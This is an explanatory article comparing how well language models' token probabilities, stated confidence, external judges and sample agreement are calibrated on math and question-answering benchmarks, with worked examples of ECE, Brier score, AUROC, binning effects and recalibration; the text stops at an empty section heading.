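# How well calibrated are a language model's own confidence, external judges and agreement among samples on math and question-answering tests?

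## What is being compared, and on which tests?

A large language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore try to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each answer is correct. This estimate is usually called confidence, though it doesn't have to come from the model that gave the answer.

A model's own confidence in an answer can be measured in several ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "Canberra". At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, such as 0.83 for "Canberra", which software can read off. The person could also ask the model how sure it is and get back "95%", which is stated confidence. Or they could show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of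 the token "True", a score known as P(True). A more invasive method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token) to predict whether the answer is right.

A different model, called an external judge, could score the answer. It is given the question and the proposed answer, but no reference answer. Or the person could ask the first model the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If seven answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the sample agreement is 70%.

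These methods differ in the resources and access they require. Token probabilities require no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway, but many commercial interfaces do not return them. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, could test scores based on token probabilities only on Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, because their access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did not include those probabilities. Stated confidence requires only text. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong to learn from.

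A judge has to read everything it scores, which takes time and money. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, spent about $500 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers in their main comparison. They also timed a reward model, a judge trained, usually on preferences between responses, to score the quality of each response. It took 0.9 seconds per answer when answers were limited to 12,000 tokens and about 2.5 seconds when the limit was 24,000. A model's grade of its own answer belongs with its other self-assessments because it comes from the same weights as the answer, although Bouchard and Chauhan count a model that grades itself as a judge.

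Sampling multiplies the computation needed to get an answer. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 extra answers to every question, though they note that fewer would do in practice. Counting matching answers also requires a rule for when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but harder for words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model may name the capital of France as "Paris", as "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. They have another language model reduce each reply to a short answer before counting. Varied wording is also a problem for token probabilities, because they measure the probability of one wording rather than of its meaning.

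### Calibration and ranking

A method is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, because even a well-calibrated method will give 80% confidence to some wrong answers.

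Ranking is separate from calibration and means whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A method can have either property without the other. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a method that assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A method that assigns 99% to the 60 right answers and 95% to the 40 wrong ones ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because its scores imply two or three errors instead of 40. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled examples, an engineer can remap the scores to calibrated probabilities, a step called recalibration. No remapping can fix the constant 60%, because answers with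 the same score would still share a score afterward.

Which property matters depends on the decision. A reviewer with time to check 50 answers out of 1,000 needs only the ranking, to pick the 50 with the lowest scores. Someone deciding whether to release an answer needs the probability that it is right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth releasing only when that probability is above 90%. If only 70% of the answers a method scores at 95% are right, using that threshold will release answers that should have been withheld. Bouchard and Chauhan propose both uses, blocking low-confidence responses or sending them to a human, and say that the threshold should depend on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake.

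### What counts as correct

Every measure of calibration or ranking requires a grade for each answer. In these studies, a person or program compares the final answer with a reference answer and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The working on a math problem doesn't count, so a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets full credit.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests new models on mathematics. MathArena used to match answers to the key with a symbolic parser, which became brittle as the problems got harder. In August 2026 it switched to a language model that compares the answer with the key. On earlier editions, this grader agreed with the true label on 99.65% of responses. Grading with the key is much easier than what an external judge does, which is to score the answer without it.

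Researchers must also decide what to do when a model gives no answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu drop those cases, which removed 36% of the responses to math problems from one of the models they tested, Qwen3 8B. On factual questions, the rate of declining depends heavily on the model and the prompt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of that test's 1,000 questions when given only the question, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models in the prompt that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. If refusals are dropped, confidence scores cover only the questions the model chose to answer. Pushing models to guess adds many answers that a good method should give low confidence.

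Errors in the answer key also distort measured calibration. When a correct answer is marked wrong, a justified confidence of 99% counts as overconfidence. The distortion is greatest at high confidence, where real errors are rare.

### The math and open-answer tests

Nine tests recur in this literature. In all of them the model has to produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from.

| Test | Questions | Form of answer | Size |
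|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Number | About 8,500, with 1,319 for testing |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic stories with varied wording | Number | 1,000 |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | Number or expression | 12,500, with 5,000 for testing |
| AIME | US invitational exam for strong high-school students | Whole number from 0 to 999 | 15 per paper |
| HMMT | Harvard–MIT student tournament | Number or expression | 30 in the February set |
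| TriviaQA | Questions by trivia enthusiasts | Name or short phrase | About 95,000 |
| NQ-Open | Real Google searches | Short phrase | 3,610 for testing |
| PopQA | Database facts, many on obscure subjects | Name or short phrase | About 14,000 |
| SimpleQA | Facts that GPT-4 found difficult | Date, name, number or place | 4,326, or 1,000 in the Verified edition |

Studies often use only part of a test. Bouchard and Chauhan sampled 1,000 questions each from GSM8K, SVAMP, PopQA and NQ-Open, while Ghasemabadi and Niu held out 18,000 questions from TriviaQA. An AIME exam is so short that researchers pool several years of exams and add problems from other competitions.

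Math and question-answering tests produce different kinds of error. A model can work towards a math answer step by step, and on a hard problem it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 78% on the harder half of HMMT but solved all but one of those 15 problems at least once. It attributed similar misses on the hardest AIME problems to unreliability, not inability. Intermediate confidence is right for problems like these. Reasoning helps less with factual recall. If a model didn't learn an obscure person's birthplace in training, more reasoning will not supply it.

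SimpleQA kept questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and SimpleQA Verified partly filtered for questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to answer correctly. Selecting for failure yields many questions that such models answer wrongly with high confidence, so a method can look overconfident on these tests and still be well calibrated on ordinary questions.

### Why multiple choice behaves differently

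The same papers often report results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The hardest part of GPQA, called Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions with up to ten options, according to the leaderboard site LLM Stats.

A blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options, a tenth of the time with ten, and once in a thousand on AIME. So a calibrated method has little reason to go below 25% on GPQA, but on PopQA it should often be close to zero. Lucky guesses also make it harder to rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model picks at random on some four-option questions, a quarter of those picks are right, and no method can distinguish them from the rest. Multiple choice also sets a minimum for sample agreement. With ten samples and four options, the leading option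 must get at least three votes, while ten free-form answers can all differ.

Token probabilities have an advantage on multiple-choice tests. As Nakkiran and colleagues note, the whole response is a single letter, so the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D form a prediction, and for base models (trained only to predict text) that prediction is often calibrated. But each probability is for a letter, and the answer that letter stands for depends on the order of the options. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows one physics question in two sample prompts, with the right value, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, as option C in one and option D in the other. A model that favours C regardless of content will have different confidence in the same physical answer in the two prompts. Good calibration on multiple-choice tests is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on open-ended answers.

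### Few errors left at the frontier

By late 2026 the strongest models scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, compared with 65% for experts with PhDs. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. MathArena has retired all its competition benchmarks because of saturation and the risk that the problems had leaked into training data. Google DeepMind's results table for its Gemini 4 models includes none of the tests described here.

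Tests of factual recall stayed difficult for longer. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still did not answer about 280 of the questions correctly.

Confidence is hard to evaluate when accuracy is nearly perfect. A score of 96.3% on 198 questions means about seven wrong answers. A method that assigns 96% confidence to every answer will look almost perfectly calibrated. AUROC also becomes very unstable, because moving one of the seven wrong answers from the lowest confidence score to the highest lowers it by a seventh, or about 0.14.

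One way around the problem is to study weaker models. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, which correctly answered 45% to 63% of the competition problems and 34% to 64% of the TriviaQA questions. In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered 28% of NQ-Open questions. These models make plenty of errors, but they are far weaker than the ones most people now use, and it is uncertain whether any given finding also applies to them.

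The alternative is to use harder questions, such as those in ArXivMath, a test that MathArena now builds from recent research papers, with a new edition most months. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on the platform, scored 45.7%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers on the August edition and presented all of them as guesses. This is encouraging, but 13 errors is a small sample, and the usefulness of the warning depends on how many right answers the model also presented as guesses.

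## How is calibration error computed, and when does it mislead?

The measures of calibration and ranking need only a confidence and a grade for each answer. Most benchmarks already make both available, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most existing figures come from separate studies, which don't all compute them the same way.

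### Four measures on the same 100 answers

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0. It finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 equal-width bins, which became the usual choice.

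Suppose a method scores 100 answers and uses only three confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The ECE is (0.4 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.08, so confidence differs from accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so ECE alone doesn't show whether a method is overconfident or underconfident. In this example, the method is overconfident in both bins that have a gap.

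The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence c and its grade y:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, 361 times as much. Over the 100 answers, the Brier score is 0.1835. If the method had used the true accuracy of each group (0.85, 0.75 and 0.35), the score would have been 0.1715. The difference of 0.012 comes from miscalibration. The remaining 0.1715 depends on how well the three groups separate right answers from wrong ones, so a Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking.

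Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Always predicting the average accuracy a gives a Brier score of a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 on a test where the model gets half the answers right and 0.09 where it gets 90% right. A score of 0.10 is therefore good on the harder test and worse than a constant on the easier one. The Brier skill score corrects for this:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / (a × (1 − a))

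In the example a is 0.71, so the skill score is 1 − 0.1835/0.2059, or about 0.11. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the same idea for prediction-market questions, with the base rate of the events as the constant. The comparison is slightly harsh, since nobody knows the average accuracy before grading the answers. In a similar comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence, and several had worse Brier scores than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

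AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which make 2,059 right-wrong pairs. The right answer scores higher in 1,172 pairs and ties in 595. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.71, which matches the accuracy only by coincidence. Giving ties no credit would lower it to 0.57, so the treatment of ties matters a great deal when a method gives few distinct scores.

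A second method might give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.71:

| Measure | Three confidence values | Always 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.184 | 0.206 |
| Brier skill score (higher is better) | 0.11 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Since a constant can have a perfect ECE, a low ECE is worth little unless an AUROC or a Brier skill score accompanies it.

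### How the bins change the result

Binning can hide errors. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. Every confidence is wrong by 0.10, but the bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so its gap is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

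The bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of answers. Equal-width bins work poorly when most confidence scores are high, as they often are. The highest bin then lumps most of the answers together, and the lower bins hold too few to measure accuracy reliably. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two schemes on simulated data with a known calibration error, designed to imitate real image classifiers. Equal-count bins consistently gave estimates closer to the true error.

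That advice works less well for stated confidence. If a model gives 95% as its confidence for more than half its answers, equal-count binning must split those identical scores between several bins. The split is arbitrary, and chance differences in accuracy between those bins add to the ECE.

Small changes in confidence can also make ECE jump when they move answers across a bin edge. If a method gives 0.5 to every answer and half the answers are right, its ECE is 0. If it instead gives 0.501 to the right answers and 0.499 to the wrong ones, a bin edge at 0.5 puts the two groups in separate bins, and the ECE rises to 0.499.

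In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) replaced the bins with a moving average. At each point on the confidence scale, their measure averages the differences between grade and confidence, giving most weight to answers with confidence near that point. It then adds up the sizes of these averages across the scale. The weights follow a bell curve, and a wider curve gives a lower error because more over- and underconfidence cancels out. To avoid choosing the width arbitrarily, they set it equal to the error it produces. Binary search can find this width, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

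In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, SmoothECE is only about 0.02. For the 100 answers in the table it is 0.08, the same as ECE, because no group is underconfident to offset the overconfident ones. The two measures often differ on real data. On one set of predictions, Błasiok and Nakkiran found a 15-bin ECE of 0.161 and a SmoothECE of 0.138. Nakkiran and colleagues use SmoothECE for language models, so small differences between their figures and another study's ECE may come from the measure.

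### Short tests exaggerate the error

Finer bins reveal hidden calibration errors, but on a short test they also make a well-calibrated method look miscalibrated. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, for a total of 60 problems. Suppose a perfectly calibrated method spreads its confidence evenly over ten bins on such a test, with six problems in each. In the bin centred on 0.75, it should get 4.5 problems right on average. The closest it can come is four or five, and either leaves a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. About a third of the time, chance produces a larger gap.

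The average size of that gap follows from the binomial distribution. If a bin holds n problems and the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Under a normal approximation, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that. With n = 6, the gap averages 0.129 over bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, or 0.131 using exact binomial probabilities. A method whose true calibration error is zero therefore has an expected ECE of about 0.13.

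The false error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems. With the same distribution over ten bins, the expected ECE would be 0.04 for 600 problems and about 0.03 for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. The false error also depends on how much the confidence scores vary. If a calibrated method gave all 60 AIME problems a confidence of 0.9, its expected ECE would be only 0.03. A short test therefore favours methods that hardly vary their confidence, although varied confidence is more useful.

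Roelofs and colleagues found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so small test sets make good and bad methods look more alike than they are. They also simulated how often a researcher would detect real miscalibration at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These simulations used squared gaps instead of absolute ones, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE.

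Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the bias in estimates of calibration error. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that subtracts the expected effect of chance from each bin. Roelofs and colleagues increase the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias and finds the number of bins that minimizes those limits.

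Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) proved in *V-ECE* that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting. They instead estimate a lower bound, and their estimate is on average no higher than the true error. Their program uses part of the data to learn a correction to the scores, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. Random patterns don't inflate the result because the correction is tested on answers that weren't used to learn it.

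A simpler check, which needs no new estimator, is to keep a method's confidence scores but replace the real grades with random ones, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 has an 80% chance of being marked correct. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE that a perfectly calibrated method with the same scores would get. If the ECE computed from the real grades falls within that range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

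AUROC is also noisy on short tests. For stated confidence from a single response, Del and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.08 on the 60 AIME problems, compared with 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.01 on GSM8K. Even the 0.08 understates the uncertainty, because they repeatedly redrew the models' responses but kept the same problems.

### Coarse scores

Some methods produce only a few distinct scores. Agreement among ten samples can take only ten values, from 0.1 to 1.0, and agreement among four samples can take only four. The ten values fall on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Each value gets its own bin if the program assigns edges to the bin below, but if it assigns them to the bin above, 0.9 and 1.0 share the last bin and their errors can cancel. Del and colleagues reported AUROC instead of calibration metrics, partly because the precision of agreement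 depends on the number of samples.

Stated confidence is coarse too, even though a model could write any number. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Someone who wanted at least 98% accuracy would have to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower threshold rejected 23.6% but gave 97.9% accuracy.

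Such gaps affect the accuracy-rejection curve, which measures ranking. To draw it, a researcher rejects the least confident answers first and plots the accuracy of those that remain. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers remain. The area under the curve summarizes the method's performance, and a larger area is better.

The difficulty is what to draw between two available thresholds. Linear interpolation joins the points with a straight line, as if accuracy rose gradually. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next threshold. The two methods with 100 answers show how much this can matter:

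| Method | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Three confidence values | 0.851 | 0.802 |
| Always 0.71 | 0.855 | 0.710 |

With the constant score, one can only keep everything, at 71% accuracy, or reject everything. Linear interpolation draws a line from 0.71 up to 1, which includes accuracies that no threshold can achieve. Counting those accuracies makes a score with no information rank above an informative one.

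Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect with real models. They compared five methods on four text-classification datasets and averaged the areas. One method, consistency sampling, measures agreement among samples, in this case four. For Qwen3-32B, it ranked first with linear interpolation, at 0.808, and last with stepwise interpolation, at 0.683. The area for token probabilities, which vary continuously, was 0.723 with both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, token probabilities were unavailable, and consistency sampling fell from first to last among the remaining four methods.

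The stepwise result is more credible, because an engineer can only use thresholds that exist. The AUROC results are consistent with this: consistency sampling scored 0.57 for Qwen3-32B, the lowest of the five methods and not far above guessing. But the tasks were judging sentiment, topic and product relevance, with a fixed list of labels. The results don't show how well agreement ranks answers to math problems, or how it performs with more than four samples. The finding is mainly a reason to check how a study drew its curves. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code behind several earlier papers and found that linear interpolation, or something close to it, was common.

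They also make stated confidence less coarse by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, rather than taking "95%" literally. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and rejecting 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. The method takes no more computation than asking for the confidence, but it requires access to token probabilities.

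### Differences in accuracy and missing answers

Accuracy limits how high an overconfident model's ECE can be. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q|. A model that is always 100% confident therefore has an ECE of 1 − a, which is 0.03 on a test where it gets 97% right and 0.70 on one where it gets 30% right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that this distorts comparisons between models. Across 40 comparisons on question-answering and reasoning datasets, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE (a correlation of 0.67 in absolute value). One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the questions. Another is to give more weight to the stronger model's errors until its weighted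 accuracy matches the weaker model's. After either kind of adjustment, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be the worse calibrated of the two.

However, the reweighted score no longer measures calibration in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to match a model with 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.30. The adjustment helps compare how two models assign confidence, but it doesn't show whether a model's "90%" can be trusted.

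The problem disappears when several methods score the same answers from the same model, because the accuracy is identical. Sample agreement is an exception if it scores the most common answer while the other methods score a single response. The most common answer is often more accurate, so part of any difference in ECE may come from better answers.

Missing answers also change the accuracy and therefore the ECE. Suppose that the 20 responses at 0.55 in the example had run out of space before giving an answer. Dropping them would reduce the ECE from 0.08 to 0.05, because it would remove the worst-calibrated group. AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.58, because those responses were the easiest to identify as doubtful. Counting them as wrong at the same confidence would instead raise the ECE to 0.15. Del and colleagues removed less than 1% of their questions for lack of a valid response, too few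 to matter much.

### Recalibration

Recalibrating a method's scores requires a set of graded answers separate from the final test set. Guo and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution. A correction learned on grade-school problems may therefore fail on competition problems.

Two of the three common methods adjust the logit of the confidence c, z = ln(c / (1 − c)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, and then convert the result back to a probability.

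- **Temperature scaling** divides z by a single number T. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5.
- **Platt scaling** replaces z with a × z + b. It can shift all the scores up or down as well as stretch or compress them.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score rises. It can follow almost any rising pattern, but it needs more data to avoid fitting chance variation.

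Fitting each method to the 100 answers in the example gives these results:

| | Original | Temperature (T ≈ 1.5) | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with accuracy 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Group with accuracy 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Group with accuracy 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
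| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Temperature scaling cannot turn 0.55 into 0.35, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Platt scaling corrects the average confidence but makes the middle group underconfident, so the ECE does not change. Isotonic regression looks perfect only because it is tested on the same answers used to fit it. The lowest group's accuracy of 0.35 comes from 20 answers and has a standard error of about 0.11, so new answers would probably give a different accuracy. None of the three methods changes the AUROC, because they all keep the groups in the same order.

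Simple corrections often work better than flexible ones on real image classifiers. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 5.0%. But choosing between the methods requires a good measure of calibration. Roelofs and colleagues found that selecting by the usual 15-bin ECE identified the best of three recalibration methods for only three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven of ten using their own estimator.

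Recalibration also matters when comparing reward models with probes. A reward model's score isn't a probability and can be any number, such as 4.2 or −1. The model is usually trained to score the better of two responses higher, so adding 5 to every score would leave its preferences unchanged. Researchers can map the scores to between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score), which turns 4.2 into 0.985. But adding 5 to each score first would make almost every answer look almost certain to be correct. The resulting ECE therefore depends on an arbitrary zero point as well as on how well the scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

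Comparing a probe's ECE or Brier score with that of raw rewards favors the probe, because it was trained on graded answers to produce probabilities and the reward model never had those labels. This affects studies such as Ghasemabadi and Niu's, which compares reward models with a small probe trained on a model's hidden states. For a fair comparison of calibration, researchers would recalibrate both methods on the same graded answers. They can also compare AUROC, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

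## How well do a model's token probabilities and stated confidence match its accuracy?

Recalibration requires graded answers, which many users of language models don't have. They can still get a confidence score from the model's token probabilities, from P(True) or by asking the model for a percentage. Each method works on a single answer and needs no extra training, but nothing guarantees that the score equals the probability that the answer is right.

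### Computing a score from one answer

Suppose a model writes an answer of three tokens, which it gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. There are several ways to combine them:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Length-normalized probability | Cube root of 0.513 | 0.80 |
| Mean token probability | (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.82 |
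| Minimum token probability | Lowest of the three | 0.60 |

The sequence probability shrinks with every token, so long answers get low scores even when they are right. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the nth root of the sequence probability for an answer of n tokens. The minimum token probability is useful when one doubtful token, such as a digit in a date, can make the whole answer wrong.

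Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't write. At each step it is −Σ p ln p, summed over every possible token, and a higher value means more uncertainty. If the 0.60 token has two alternatives at 0.30 and 0.10, the entropy at that step is 0.90. If it has 40 alternatives at 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15, although the written token has the same probability. Entropy can rank answers, but it isn't a probability, so its calibration error can't be calculated until someone converts it to a probability.

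Unlike stated confidence, P(True) requires a calculation. Researchers can divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.56 and "False" has a probability of 0.14, P(True) is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14), or 0.80.

### Wording, length and reasoning

A sequence probability is the chance that the model writes a particular sequence of tokens. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives 0.50 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris", 0.15 to a full sentence naming Paris and 0.05 to "Lyon". It names Paris 95% of the time, but the sequence probability of "Paris" is only 0.50. The 95% is how often the model gives that answer, which may differ from how often answers with that probability are right.

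Length normalization can instead make scores too high. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the first token of each of two four-token names, and the remaining three tokens of each name are certain. Each name then gets a score of 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5, although at most one of them is right.

Long reasoning makes token probabilities less informative. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning with a length-normalized probability of 0.90, then a one-token answer. Cutting the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.10 lowers the score for the whole response only from 0.900 to 0.898. Scoring the answer alone doesn't solve the problem, because if the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly write 42 next, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

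Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, scored whole responses in this way. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of 0.219 for token probabilities and 0.075 for stated confidence. Only 8.5% of its graded answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.085 of the 0.219, and the rest must be underconfidence. The smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning showed the opposite pattern, with 0.094 for token probabilities and 0.149 for stated confidence. So reasoning doesn't always make token probabilities less well calibrated than stated confidence.

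### Conflicting early results

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True) and helped establish that models can give calibrated confidence under a suitable prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that, for models fine-tuned with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, estimated by sampling. But in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023), stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated, and agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence.

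Later comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence also disagreed. They tested different models, and post-training can harm the calibration of token probabilities. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) showed that the result can change even when the model and its answers stay the same.

### The same answers after different prompts

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic subjects), all without answer options. Each of the 20 model-dataset pairs had 734 to 1,155 answers.

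Their prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, then computed the length-normalized probability of the answer after different text. These are the averages over the 20 pairings:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
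| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

When token probabilities were read after the bare question, their ECE differed from that of stated confidence by an average of 0.304, ignoring which was higher. Reading them in the original prompt instead changed this gap by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average change was 0.189. On each measure, changing the prompt reversed which method was better in eight of the 20 pairings, counting only reversals too large to attribute to sampling noise.

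The average ECE of token probabilities hardly changed between the two prompts, but only because large errors in opposite directions happened to be about the same size. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings, and 0.732 in the original prompt, above accuracy in all 20. At these averages, a model that is right 70% of the time would look very underconfident after the bare question and almost perfectly calibrated in the original prompt, while a model that is right 30% of the time would go from somewhat underconfident to extremely overconfident.

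The effect on ranking was more consistent. In all 20 pairings, token probabilities ranked answers better in the original prompt than after the bare question. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to answer briefly. With the question alone, the average AUROC was 0.549 when the reply began with "Answer:". Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.722, probably because a chat model would otherwise reply in a sentence, so the probability of a bare name depends on the format as well as the fact. Asking for a probability barely affected ranking but raised the token scores.

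Kim and Kang found the same pattern in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in base models, and the original prompt improved ranking in only nine of 20 pairings. When they gave the models SciQ and MMLU questions with lettered options, the better ranking method never changed. They did not test closed models or have models reason before answering. For short answers from open models, the results support reading token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, where they ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. However, their ECE of 0.308 is far too high to use them as probabilities without recalibration.

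### Rewording the prompt or changing the answer

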